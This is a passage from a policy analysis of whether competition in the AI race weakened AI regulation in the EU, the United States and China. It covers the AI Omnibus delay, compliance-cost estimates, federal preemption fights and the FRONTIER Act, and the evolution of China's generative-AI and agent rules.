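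Fear of falling behind is easier to find in the Commission's papers than in the law. The proposal mentions competitiveness in its first sentence and repeats the EU's aim of global leadership in AI a few pages later. The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025), published with the proposal, cites Draghi's report on how accumulated rules can harm competitiveness. It also quotes national leaders' October 2025 call for ambitious simplification of digital law. So the decision-makers did cite international competition, at least in general terms.

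But the Commission was simplifying much more than AI law. Since February 2025 it has proposed about a dozen omnibus bills on subjects including defence, energy, chemicals and agriculture (Stan, 2026, *Europe's red-tape bonfire has pleased almost no one*). Worry about the European economy as a whole can explain all of these bills, including the one or two that an AI race could also explain. The race probably made the AI Act a more urgent target of a simplification campaign that would have existed anyway.

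American pressure was prominent but explains the delay less well. On 11 February 2025 Vice President JD Vance told the Paris summit that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry just as it was taking off, and that the United States would not accept foreign governments tightening the screws on American technology companies. The Commission published its simplification programme the same day, so it can't have been responding to the speech. The tariff threats of August 2025 came before the Omnibus and could have influenced it. The American commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, tied relief from steel tariffs to softer digital rules that November, five days after the Commission published the Omnibus. Most of these threats concerned digital taxes and the EU's laws on online platforms, and the high-risk rules for AI were a side issue.

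EU officials denied that any foreign country had influenced the proposal, though Heinrich-Böll-Stiftung's *AI deregulation sweeps both sides of the Atlantic* mentions rumours that they had discussed changes to the Act with the Trump administration. The denial proves little, and the law's contents are better evidence. The law keeps the model rules that matter most to American developers and, in the middle of a trade dispute, adds a ban prompted by an American chatbot, so if Washington was the main cause of the delay, it gained rather little from it.

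The Commission received 512 responses when it asked for evidence in autumn 2025. Companies and business associations sent 63% of them, and non-governmental organisations sent 9%. A broad majority of the businesses, especially large ones, wanted the high-risk rules to start later, and suggested delays ranging from 6 to 24 months. Almost all the non-governmental organisations opposed a delay. Many small companies asked for guidance and subsidised inspections, and did not necessarily want the law changed.

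The Heinrich-Böll-Stiftung, a foundation close to the German Greens, emphasises lobbying by big American technology companies. But European manufacturers also wanted the delay, and they had more to gain from it because so many high-risk systems are parts of industrial products. Their main argument was that Europe could fall behind, which makes lobbying hard to separate from race pressure.

Most likely, late standards gave the EU a good reason to postpone these particular rules, and anxiety about competitiveness made its leaders willing to use it. Because that anxiety was partly about AI, the delay is a case of race pressure contributing to weaker rules, but it is weak evidence that race pressure alone was enough to weaken them. It is even weaker evidence of a race to the bottom, because the EU did not undercut anyone's rules, and its rules for frontier models remained the strictest part of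 the Act for the companies in the race.

### Do the rules slow innovation?

In 2021 the European Commission estimated that complying with the rules would be fairly cheap, whereas the case for delay assumes that it is expensive. For an average AI system costing €170,000 to develop, the Commission priced the working time that each duty would require. Data checks came to €2,763, documentation to €4,390 and information for users to €3,627, nearly €11,000 in all. Companies would do about a third of this work anyway, so the added cost was €6,000–7,000, or about 4% of the development cost. Inspection by an outside body, which only some systems need, would add €3,000–7,500. The Commission's *Executive Summary of the Impact Assessment Report* (2021) estimated that compliance would cost €100–500 million across the EU by 2025, excluding inspections.

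*How Much Will the Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe* (2021) gave a very different estimate of more than €30 billion by 2025. It was published by the Center for Data Innovation, part of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank funded partly by technology companies. Adding €10,733 for accuracy and robustness and €7,764 for human oversight to the Commission's three items gives €29,277, or 17% of €170,000. ITIF seems to have applied that 17% to all investment in AI.

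CEPS, the Brussels think tank that had led the underlying cost study, disputed the €30 billion figure in *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021). It pointed out that the main duties apply only to high-risk systems, which it assumed to be 10% of the total, and that most companies already do part of the work. Both objections are sound, so the figure is far too high.

ITIF had a better point about small companies. A maker of high-risk systems needs a quality management system, a documented set of procedures for checking its own work. By CEPS's own estimate, setting one up from nothing costs €193,000–330,000, and maintaining it costs €71,400 a year. ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021) reports that Commission staff said they had left this cost out because most companies making AI systems already had such a system. That is plausible for a manufacturer of medical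 devices, but a start-up could spend more on its quality system than on its first product.

The board that reviews the Commission's impact assessments had the same worry and rejected the first draft, partly because fixed costs might keep small companies out of the market. It passed the second, but the European Commission's *Regulatory Scrutiny Board Opinion* (2021) still found that the draft did not clearly justify its cost figures. The simplified quality system that the Omnibus offers to all small and medium-sized companies is a sensible answer to the problem of fixed costs, and the EU could have introduced it without a delay.

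The Commission expects the changes to the AI Act to save €297–433 million, which is close to the top of the range it once gave for the cost of compliance. The two estimates are not fully comparable, because some of the savings come from duties that lawmakers added to the Act after 2021, but the old estimate may also have been too low or the new one too high.

Better evidence comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, which took effect in May 2018. *The Short-Run Effects of GDPR on Technology Venture Investment* (Jia, Jin and Wagman, 2018) compares venture deals in the EU and the United States before and after that date. Relative to the American trend, the number of EU deals fell by about 18% and the average deal shrank by about 40%. The comparison removes the effects of changes that influenced both places equally, but it can't rule out the effects of other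 changes that happened only in Europe, and it covers only the first few months after the law took effect.

*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janssen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) followed 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019. About a third of the available apps left the store after the GDPR took effect, and the number of new apps fell by half. Few people may miss the apps that left, but the drop in new ones is more worrying because nobody can predict which of them would have become popular.

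*Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (2024), by Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues, is the work most relevant to AI. It uses records from a large cloud provider. Two years after the GDPR took effect, EU firms stored 26% less data and did 15% less processing than comparable American firms. The effect was like a 20% rise in the price of data.

These studies provide evidence that EU digital rules place some burden on innovators. They don't measure the GDPR's privacy benefits, so they can't show whether those benefits outweighed the burden. The AI Act should have a smaller overall effect, since the GDPR covers nearly every company that handles personal data, while the Commission expected 5–15% of AI systems to be high-risk. For young companies with high-risk systems, the effect could be as large as the GDPR's.

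Nobody can measure the effect of the high-risk rules in the same way yet, because they have never applied, so the evidence is mostly complaints. In a consultation in spring 2025, 52 AI developers named uncertainty about the Act's scope and requirements as the major obstacle to compliance, according to the European Commission. Companies that dislike a rule are more likely to answer such a consultation, but the complaint is specific enough to take seriously. If uncertainty is the problem, waiting another 16 months will help only if the standards and guidance arrive by then. The Parliament's research service also records the opposite view, that the Act could increase public trust and give companies the legal clarity to innovate more confidently (EPRS, 2026).

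The Act is a poor explanation for Europe's weakness in frontier models. American companies were already far ahead when ChatGPT appeared in 2022, nearly two years before the Act came into force.

### Do European rules help China?

ITIF's *Foreign Regulations Are Undermining Western AI Competitiveness and Benefiting China* argues that EU rules hold back not only Europe but also the American companies that compete with China. Meta spent 590,000 engineering hours, a year's work for 355 engineers, complying with the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for large platforms. That law designated five American companies and only one Chinese service. American companies have paid 83% of all GDPR fines, although they account for only 10% of the EU's imports of information and communications services.

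Hardly any of this concerns the AI Act, which ITIF mentions mainly for its fines of up to 7% of global revenue. The 355 engineers are only about half a percent of Meta's staff of more than 70,000. A country's share of service imports is also a poor measure of how much personal data its companies handle in Europe, where Google and Meta have far more users than most of their rivals. Chinese companies are fined too. In 2025 the Irish regulator fined TikTok €530 million for sending Europeans' data to China, and the AI Act also covers Chinese companies.

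ITIF also points out that Chinese models' share of the world market for language models rose from 3% to 13% in the two months after DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. The growth was strongest in developing countries, where EU law does not apply, and the release of a cheap, capable model is enough to explain it. ITIF's argument would be stronger if it identified customers who chose a Chinese model because an EU rule had delayed an American one. Such delays do happen; according to ITIF, Microsoft launched its AI assistant late in Europe because of uncertainty about the Digital Markets Act. Europeans who had to wait could have turned to a Chinese assistant, but they could also have used ChatGPT.

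### Too little or too much

Critics disagree about whether the Omnibus changed much. The legal scholar Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real". She thinks the Act requires too much of high-risk systems and that the EU has delayed this problem without fixing it. Businesses that wanted deregulation are also unhappy. Stan reports complaints that the wider simplification drive is slow, costly and complicated.

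The Heinrich-Böll-Stiftung reports that more than 120 civil society organisations called the Commission's plans "the biggest rollback of digital rights in EU history". They were criticising a larger package than the AI Omnibus, and some of the most controversial parts of that package, such as wider use of personal data to train AI, are in a separate bill to amend the GDPR. The description doesn't fit the AI Omnibus well on its own, because the Omnibus keeps nearly all of the Act's main requirements.

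Raposo is mostly right about the text of the law, but the delay is more than "cosmetic". Job applicants rejected by a badly tested program will have to wait until December 2027 for protections that the EU had promised for August 2026. The Commission was inconsistent about the effect on fundamental rights. In its proposal, the Commission said it did not expect the changes to alter the Act's impact on these rights, but its staff accepted in an accompanying paper that the delay could postpone the benefits for them, and judged this proportionate. The Commission did not prepare a full impact assessment, saying the amendments were technical.

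The Commission is now reviewing the combined effect of all its digital laws and may propose more changes before its term ends in 2029. If the standards are ready by late 2027, the EU will no longer be able to cite their absence as a reason to postpone the high-risk rules again.

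## American AI rules and the argument that regulation helps China

Unlike the EU, which had an AI law to postpone, the United States has never had a comprehensive one, so Americans have argued about whether to regulate AI at all and whether the federal government or the states should do it. They bring up China far more openly than EU policymakers did.

### Washington against the states

President Joe Biden's executive order of October 2023 was the closest the federal government came to a rule for frontier models. It required companies to tell the government when they trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and to share their safety test results. Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Three days later he signed a replacement, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), in which he promised to "solidify our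 position as the global leader in AI".

Republicans in Congress then tried to stop the states from regulating AI. In May 2025 the House passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws as part of Trump's main tax and spending bill. That month Senator Ted Cruz, its leading supporter in the Senate, said the way to beat China was to "outrace them in innovation, not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations". The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove the moratorium. The White House later tried and failed to add it to a defence bill, according to *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them*, a partisan account by a Democratic congresswoman (Trahan, 2026).

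Trump issued an executive order on state AI laws in December 2025. The order, published by the White House as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), opens with the claim that leadership in AI will bring the country "dominance across many domains". Trump told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state laws that were more than "minimally burdensome", and told the Commerce Department to list such laws. He also threatened to withhold federal grants, including broadband money, from states with such laws. His stated reason was that a clutter of state rules was too risky in the race with China, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026).

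A president cannot cancel a state law by executive order, so the threat depended on lawsuits and money. By mid-June 2026, the White House had given no sign of using either.

### Audits in exchange for preemption

On 4 June 2026 Trahan and a Republican colleague, Jay Obernolte of California, published a 269-page draft that would have barred states for three years from enforcing laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models. In return, frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have had to publish their plans for handling catastrophic risks and undergo audits twice a year. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) notes that these duties would also have lapsed after three years.

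The audits in the federal draft would have been stricter than the ones in Illinois, the first state to require them. An Illinois auditor checks whether a company follows its own safety policies. Under the federal draft, the auditor would also have judged whether the policies were good enough.

The draft left unclear how much state law would survive. Trahan's office said it would "federalize" the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois, but the text did not distinguish this from preempting them, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) points out. DLA Piper thought the draft could preempt all three laws. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) reported that the Illinois law would survive, which is hard to reconcile with the sponsors' description.

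The House Democrats' AI commission opposed the draft within hours. Chip Roy, a conservative Republican from Texas, called preemption a "non-starter". The industry group NetChoice objected to the audits because they might expose trade secrets. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that campaigns for AI safety rules, said the draft would turn the minimum standard set by the states into a federal maximum.

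Obernolte and Trahan introduced a revised bill, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Trahan's office describes duties that increase with a developer's size. Anyone who uses more than 10^26 operations to train a model would have to publish a report on it and disclose serious safety incidents. Developers that had spent at least $1 billion on AI in three years would need an annual audit. Those that had spent at least $10 billion and had revenue above $5 billion would also need a licensed outside body to assess them continuously.

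The bill would also let the commerce secretary suspend the development or use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. None of the three state laws gives officials that power. This version would preempt only state rules on catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reports, and the summary gives no expiry date for the preemption.

The FRONTIER Act would have made the rules for the largest developers stricter, by the definition of stringency used here, even though it would have stopped states from going further. Preemption therefore does not always mean deregulation. The bill included a fairly demanding substitute for state rules, unlike the ten-year moratorium, which would have removed them without replacing them. It went to two House committees the day it was introduced, and Congress had not passed it by the November elections.

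### Would lighter rules keep the United States ahead?

The most detailed examination of the China argument is *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025). Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, calls the argument the "Regulation Sacrifice". In his account, governments believe they should win first and regulate later, because each month of extra speed is worth more to national security than any risk that near-term oversight could reduce. He argues that this reasoning depends on three premises, all of which he thinks are false: that a lead gained by deregulating lasts, that rules slow developers down substantially, and that the speed gained is worth more to security than the risk regulation would avoid.

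**The argument assumes that a lead gained by deregulating would last.** The best defence of this is that frontier AI is hard to copy without a great deal of money and hardware. A single very large data centre can cost $100 billion, and export controls keep the best chips from China. Customers who have built one company's model into their software are also slow to switch. Google told the White House in March 2025 that a "pro-innovation approach" was essential to ensuring that "America's lead endures".

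Abiri replies that America's lead was already shrinking. In Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two anonymous answers, the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025.

This is a good answer to anyone who promises permanent dominance, but a country that is only months ahead has more to lose from a three-month delay than one that is years ahead. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, a close rival tempts the leader to cut corners. The evidence against "win first, regulate later" therefore supports a more modest argument, that the United States can't risk slowing down at all.

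Abiri could give a stronger reply than he does. If followers learn mostly from the leader, as Gan assumes, lighter rules that speed up American companies also speed up their Chinese competitors somewhat. A month saved in California would then add less than a month to the American lead.

**Rules slow developers down substantially.** OpenAI told the White House in March 2025 that state AI laws could impose burdensome requirements that would hurt the economy and "undermine" national security. It also warned of a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030". Google asked the federal government to preempt state laws on frontier models. Their strongest argument concerns time and uncertainty more than money. A company might have to satisfy dozens of regulators with different definitions, and a review lasting months is a long delay when models improve every few months.

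Abiri answers that well-designed rules can speed up innovation, but much of his evidence doesn't show this. He cites a 40% cut in the time to authorisation under a British scheme that lets financial companies test products under supervision. That cut is measured against Britain's normal approval process, so it shows that a lighter procedure is faster than a heavier one. His figures from IBM concern the company's own data management, not a law. He also presents a survey as early evidence on AI regulation, but its questions to investors were about digital assets, a term that usually means cryptocurrencies.

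The example of American drug approval even helps Abiri's opponents. The median review of a new drug fell from 26.6 months to 9.9 after Congress gave the regulator more money and set deadlines, but a ten-month wait before each AI release could still use up the entire American lead over China. Abiri accepts that bad rules can be costly and cites the Dodd-Frank Act, which raised banks' costs by more than $50 billion a year. The studies of EU privacy law also found costs for young companies.

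The American rules in dispute don't make developers wait for a regulator's permission to release a model. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require the largest developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. If the FRONTIER Act forced a company in its top tier to employ 100 compliance staff at $500,000 each, the annual cost of $50 million would be at most about 1.5% of what such a company spends on AI.

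The emergency powers in the FRONTIER Act could cause a much longer delay. A provisional suspension could last 45 days and a final one 90 days, about four and a half months in all, and renewal is possible. A delay that long would matter in a close race, but it could happen only after an official finding of imminent catastrophic risk, when most people would want one.

Trahan says experience has "debunked" the China argument, because SB 53 has applied since January 2026 and many of the leading AI companies are still in California. Her facts are right, but they are weak evidence because eleven months is a short trial and moving researchers to escape a law that mainly requires paperwork would be expensive. Her example shows that a light rule hasn't driven companies away, but a stricter one still might.

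**The speed is worth more than the risk.** Supporters argue that the strongest country can deter attacks and that its rivals won't wait. In 2023 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told the Senate that AI posed extraordinarily grave threats to national security within two to three years, but also that pausing American development would hand the technology's power to "adversaries who do not share our values". Vance similarly warned in his Paris speech that authoritarian governments were using AI to strengthen their armed forces and surveillance.

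Abiri thinks deregulation makes a country less secure at every stage. In the near term, it leaves people exposed to cyberattacks and mass-produced disinformation. Later, models could help small groups build biological weapons, and eventually companies could deploy systems that nobody controls. The country would gain only a temporary advantage over a rival and might suffer lasting damage.

His own evidence complicates his argument, because if capabilities spread within months, dangerous ones do too, and an American safety rule does not bind a Chinese company that releases a similar model for anyone to download. The rule might protect against a terrorist looking for help with a weapon for only as many months as deregulation would add to the American lead. It can do much more against a system that escapes its developer's control, since the leading companies are American and are likely to build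 the most dangerous systems first. The case for regulating them despite Chinese competition is therefore stronger for accidents than for misuse.

Few American politicians hold the extreme view Abiri attacks, that speed matters more than any reduction in risk. Most argue about particular rules, and a politician who mentions the race may be arguing for weaker rules or stricter ones. Jay Obernolte, for example, invoked the race to promote a bill with many audit requirements. His office quotes him as saying that the bill would "ensure the United States remains the global leader in AI".

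### Which rules became weaker

The United States has repealed an AI rule, failed to pass others and delayed at least one. Only the repeal and delay relaxed requirements that companies already faced or had to prepare for.

| Measure | What happened | Effect on stringency |
|---|---|---|
| Biden's reporting duty | Trump revoked it in January 2025 | Lower |
| California's SB 1047 | The governor vetoed it in September 2024 | None, as it never became law |
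| Colorado's law on high-risk AI | Legislators moved its start from February to June 2026 | Lower for five months |
| Ten-year moratorium on state laws | The Senate removed it in July 2025 | None |
| SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 | The states enacted them in 2025 and 2026 | Higher, as each takes effect |
| FRONTIER Act | Congress had not passed it by the November 2026 elections | None so far |

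Frontier developers face stricter rules now than when Trump took office. California's SB 53 uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations as Biden's order did. Biden's order required private reports to the government, but SB 53 also requires published safety plans and allows California to fine companies that break the law. Trump's December order doesn't seem to have deterred state legislators, who introduced more AI bills in 2026 than in 2025. Some of the sponsors were Republicans.

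Even the White House has moved slightly towards oversight. A few days before the Obernolte–Trahan draft came out, Trump signed an order for federal agencies to review new frontier models, though companies can decline to take part.

It is hard to know what legislators would have written if nobody had worried about competition. SB 1047 would have required developers of very large models to take precautions against catastrophes and to be able to shut the models down. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, and a year later he signed the much lighter SB 53. ABC News reports that states have generally retreated from broad bills that governors considered too onerous for the industry, and now write narrower ones. Fear of losing business probably contributed, but governors worry about companies moving to Texas as well as about China. In this milder form of the race to the bottom, states still add rules,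 but weaker ones than they might have.

Colorado delayed its AI law for reasons that had little to do with China. The law, passed in 2024, requires companies to take care that AI doesn't discriminate in decisions about jobs, loans or housing. The legislature postponed the law in August 2025 after companies and consumer groups failed to agree on a rewrite.

### Ideology, money and federalism

Ideology explains the repeal of Biden's AI order better than the race does. The Republican platform had promised the repeal in July 2024, and Trump carried it out in an order that revoked dozens of Biden's measures at once. The AI order was the 59th measure listed, item (ggg), according to CounselStack's *15 U.S.C. · Chapter 119*, an annotated copy of the federal code. DeepSeek released R1 the day Trump signed the order, so the shock that followed can't have influenced the decision. A week later David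 Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, used R1 to justify the repeal, writing that it showed Trump had been right.

Both of Trump's orders express concern about ideological bias in AI. In January 2025 he called for AI "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas". According to AGORA's *Executive Order on Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, an entry in a database of AI laws, the December order directs officials to look for state laws that mandate ideological bias or require models to alter truthful answers. Colorado's law was the order's main example. This objection does not depend on competition with China.

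Commercial interest is the best rival explanation for the push for preemption. OpenAI and Google made their case to the White House two months before the House passed the moratorium. They would prefer one federal rule to fifty state ones even without a foreign competitor, because complying with fifty costs more. The technology industry has also cited competition with China when opposing other rules. Navigating AI Risks' *Regulate or Compete?* records that Mark Zuckerberg warned Congress at a privacy hearing about falling behind Chinese companies. An industry association later made a similar argument against antitrust bills. Because companies give the same reason for opposing privacy, antitrust and AI laws, that reason is weak evidence that the AI race in particular is driving them.

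Despite their money, some of the richest companies in the world lost the 99–1 vote, in large part because of federalism. Many Republicans object to the federal government overriding the states, even under a Republican president, and the Illinois legislature passed its audit law almost unanimously. When the EU postponed its rules, the delay applied in all 27 member countries, whereas Trump has no comparable way to postpone California's rules.

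The moratorium and the December order are the measures most plausibly caused by the race. Both came after a strong Chinese competitor appeared, and their supporters cited China at the time. But the Senate rejected the moratorium, and by June 2026 the order had led to no known lawsuit or loss of funding. One federal rule did disappear, but more because of party politics than the race. Competition with China has clearly changed what American politicians say about AI regulation, and it may have discouraged Congress from passing a federal law. But Congress has also failed for many years to pass a general privacy law, so competition with China is not needed to explain its inaction on AI.

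### The midterms and the next Congress

Voters seem less persuaded by the China argument than politicians are. In a Gallup survey in 2025, 80% of American adults wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety even if this slowed development. On 3 November 2026 voters in ten states decided more than 40 local measures on data centres, and chose restrictions in all but one. People may vote against a data centre because of their electricity bill, so the results are weak evidence of their views on safety rules. The restrictions could still affect the race more than SB 53 does. Goldman Sachs warned investors that temporary bans might affect about 45% of the data centre capacity that companies plan to add in the United States.

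Democrats won both houses of Congress on the same day. In *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, Hashim (2026) writes that AI did not decide most people's votes, but he thinks the result makes strong federal legislation much more likely. Leading the Future, a campaign group funded by the AI industry, lost the only competitive race it entered that night, while groups favouring safety rules did well. Hashim expects Congress to pass a tougher bill than the FRONTIER Act early in 2027, and he expects that bill to include mandatory testing and narrower preemption. Trahan is already rewriting her bill to give evaluators permanent access to the largest laboratories and to make developers report near misses.

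Any such bill still needs Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto. Hashim's early count gave Democrats perhaps 56 senators and at most 261 representatives. They would need four Republican senators to get past a filibuster, which seems achievable, but 11 Republican senators and at least 29 Republican representatives to override a veto. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) hopes the threat of a veto will produce a light-touch law. Hashim thinks Trump might sign a stricter one because he hates losing.

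Enforcement could increase without new laws. In *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), written for clients, the law firm WilmerHale advises AI companies to prepare for congressional inquiries early in the new year and to check their exposure in states that have elected new attorneys general. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects the patchwork of state laws to survive even if Congress adopts a federal standard.

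## China tightens, loosens and tightens its AI rules

A Chinese company has to test a chatbot and register it with the government before offering it to the public, which neither Washington nor California requires. Politicians who say that regulation would hand the AI race to China often picture Chinese developers working without any. The New York Times' *Move Fast, but Obey the Rules* describes companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek rushing to match American models while obeying more rules than their foreign competitors do. Most of those rules concern what a chatbot tells its users rather than how a laboratory builds the model.

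### What binds a Chinese developer

China's first binding AI rules took effect in March 2022 and cover recommendation algorithms, the software that picks which videos, news or goods each user sees. The Cyberspace Administration required platforms to register these algorithms and to let users switch off personalised recommendations. It also told platforms to "actively transmit positive energy". Scott Singer and Matt Sheehan point out in a Carnegie Endowment study (2025) that this demand is too vague to enforce. Rules on "deep synthesis", the Chinese term for deepfakes and similar content, followed in January 2023 and required labels and real-name registration.

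The register was the most useful part, because the Cyberspace Administration could extend it to chatbots. Under measures in force since August 2023, a company first tests its own model. TC260, a standards committee tied to the regulator, explained in 2024 how to do this. The developer needs at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 listed risks, from inciting subversion to discrimination, and at least 90% of the sampled answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a separate set of forbidden questions and no more than 5% of a set it should answer, so a company can't pass by making its chatbot avoid politics altogether. The regulator's specialists also check models, mainly on politically sensitive questions. Companies registered 64 generative AI services in 2023 and 238 in 2024.

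Since September 2025, companies have had to label AI-generated content with both a notice that people can see or hear and a hidden tag in the file. The January 2026 amendment to the Cybersecurity Law mostly sets tasks for the state, so it adds less than its status as a national law suggests. China Daily's *China plans to revise Cybersecurity Law to address challenges imposed by AI* (2025) describes the amendment's purpose as a better balance between development and security.

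Newer rules go beyond content. In December 2025 the Cyberspace Administration proposed rules for companion chatbots that would limit emotional manipulation and protect minors. In April 2026 ten departments issued a trial guideline telling organisations working on AI to set up ethics committees, according to the University of Turku comparison. Outside experts must review high-risk work, including systems that can sway public opinion or make their own decisions where safety is at stake. In May the Cyberspace Administration and other departments issued guidelines on agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. Developers must be able to detect, block and recover from an agent's improper behaviour, and users should keep the final say over the agent's decisions, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026).

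In *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, the legal scholar Angela Zhang argues that these rules give the Chinese public little protection and serve largely to signal to companies that the state wants AI to grow. She calls the approach strategically lenient and warns that it could lead to accidents. The enforcement record partly supports her. The five typical AI cases that the market regulator published in February 2026 were about unfair competition, such as fake DeepSeek websites. But local officials have also acted against unregistered chatbots, and a company that fails the political tests can't launch. China's rules are strict where the Party feels threatened and fairly loose elsewhere, so observers can describe them as heavy or light.

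### The April draft and the July text

The generative AI measures are the best place to look for race pressure, because the regulator published a draft on 11 April 2023, less than five months after ChatGPT appeared, and replaced it with a softer text in July. Huang, Toner and colleagues (2023) translated the draft as *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Comment)*, and AGORA has the final version, *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023).

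| Subject | April draft | July text |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Applied to "research, development, and use" | Exempt until the developer serves the public |
| Accuracy of output | Output must be "true and accurate" | Providers must take effective measures to make it more accurate |
| Training data | Providers must be able to ensure that it is true, accurate, objective and diverse | Providers must take effective measures to improve it in these respects |
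| Security assessment and registration | Every public service | Services that can shape public opinion or mobilise people |
| Forbidden output | Prevent a repeat within three months, for example by retraining | Stop it promptly, correct the model and report to the authorities |
| Identity | Users must give their real names | Registered users sign a service agreement |
| Overreliance and addiction | Protect all users | Protect minors |
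| Profiling | No profiling of users from what they type | No unnecessary collection of personal information |
| Fines | 10,000–100,000 yuan where other laws set no penalty | None of its own, but officials can suspend a service |

The changes to the rules on accuracy and training data mattered most. Language models make things up, and nobody can guarantee that billions of pages of training text are true, so a developer who followed the draft literally could not have released anything. The exemption for research was also valuable, though perhaps more as reassurance, because the draft may have covered only research that leads to a public service. The English translation refers to research in general, but the Chinese can be read either way.

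Other changes mattered less than they seem to. The highest fine in the draft was about $14,000, too little to matter to a large company. The draft's real-name rule came from the Cybersecurity Law, which stayed in force, so the requirement still applied. And a general chatbot with millions of users can shape public opinion, so the narrower rule on security assessments still covers the products that the Party cares about.

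The Cyberspace Administration dropped demands that engineers couldn't meet but kept in full the political controls that the Party needed. Both versions require output to reflect socialist core values and treat the provider as the producer of whatever its model generates. The July text also adds harm to "the nation's image" to the list of forbidden content and lets officials block foreign services that break the rules.

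Singer and Sheehan describe how this happened. Chinese scholars held roundtables and published proposed changes to the draft, and companies lobbied quietly, especially Baidu, which had just released a chatbot to a limited group of users. The National Development and Reform Commission, the economic planning agency, was the second of seven departments to sign the final measures. Signature order is a sign of influence in the Chinese bureaucracy, and the agency's job is to promote economic growth. The legal scholar Zhang Linghan summed up the new mood in the title of an analysis, "Failing to develop is the greatest threat to security."

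Even so, China had no rules specifically for generative AI services before August 2023, so the measures made its regulation stricter when they took effect, though less strict than the regulator had wanted. China's case is more like that of California, where a stricter bill failed and a lighter one became law, than that of the EU, which postponed duties it had already adopted.

### Confidence, the economy and the rules

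Singer and Sheehan see the July text as part of a longer cycle in which Chinese leaders regulate lightly and use technology for growth when they feel technologically weak, then reassert control when they feel strong.

From 2017 to early 2020, China was trying to catch up, with big plans for AI and few rules. Between 2020 and late 2022, many in the Party believed China had caught up, since Chinese companies led the world in facial recognition. The economy grew by 8.4% in 2021, so it seemed strong enough to withstand a crackdown. Regulators fined Alibaba $2.8 billion, investigated the ride-hailing company Didi and wrote the rules on algorithms and deepfakes. Then, just after Washington restricted chip sales to China, ChatGPT showed that China was behind in the kind of AI that mattered most, and China began to loosen its rules.

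Race pressure could explain why the final measures of July 2023 were looser. The pressure came before the measures, and Chinese experts argued openly for lighter rules so that China could develop. But the economy was also doing badly. Growth fell to about 3% in 2022, and youth unemployment reached 21.3% in June 2023. That July, the Party and the government also published a 31-point plan to support private business of all kinds. A government that wanted jobs would have eased the rules for Baidu even without competition from OpenAI.

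Angela Zhang's book *High Wire* (2024) describes Chinese technology regulation as prone to swings. Officials leave an industry alone while the top leadership favours it, then compete to punish it once the leadership turns against it. On this account, which doesn't depend on ChatGPT or a recession, the loosening of 2023 was partly a recovery from the excesses of the crackdown. That seems right about platforms such as Alibaba and Didi, but it explains less about chatbots, because the regulator wrote its strictest draft rules for them after the crackdown had started to fade.

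Until 2025, China's economic growth and its confidence in its AI rose and fell together, which makes their effects on the rules nearly impossible to separate. DeepSeek's success that January made Chinese AI look strong while the economy was still weak. The rules should have tightened after that if confidence drives them, or stayed loose if the economy does.

Some of the tightening after DeepSeek's breakthrough would probably have happened anyway, as officials caught up with new products. The labelling rules, the Cybersecurity Law amendment, the companion chatbot draft, the ethics guideline and the agent guidelines all followed the breakthrough, which seems to support the theory that confidence led China to tighten its rules. But the regulator had published its draft of the labelling rules in September 2024, four months before the breakthrough. Companion chatbots were worrying parents and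 legislators in the United States too. Agents hardly existed as a mass product until 2025, so there had been little to regulate.

Singer and Sheehan also mention a reason for relaxing about chatbots that is unrelated to growth. A chatbot answers one person at a time, so a forbidden answer about Tiananmen reaches one reader instead of the millions who see a viral post. As companies got better at filtering answers, the Party had less to fear from approving more chatbots.

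Competition with the United States can also make China stricter with its own developers. Some DeepSeek employees have reportedly had to hand in their passports, and officials have told leading AI researchers to avoid travelling to the United States. These measures protect secrets without making models safer, but they are probably the most direct effect of the race on people in Chinese laboratories.

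### The AI law that left the plan and came back

The State Council, China's cabinet, listed a draft general AI law in its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024. In its 2025 plan, it promised only to work on legislation for AI's "healthy development", and Trivium China's *Still no timeline for an AI Law* (2025) noted that the law had not risen in priority.

Singer and Sheehan see the delay as part of the pro-growth turn after ChatGPT, when officials chose to add to existing rules piece by piece. A departmental measure is also much easier to rewrite than a statute. The timing does not fit the theory of confidence and control well, because the draft law disappeared from the legislative plan in May 2025, four months after DeepSeek had restored China's confidence. Removal does not always mean that a law has been abandoned. According to Geopolitechs, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, rules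 on protecting children online went in and out of legislative plans several times before the government adopted them.

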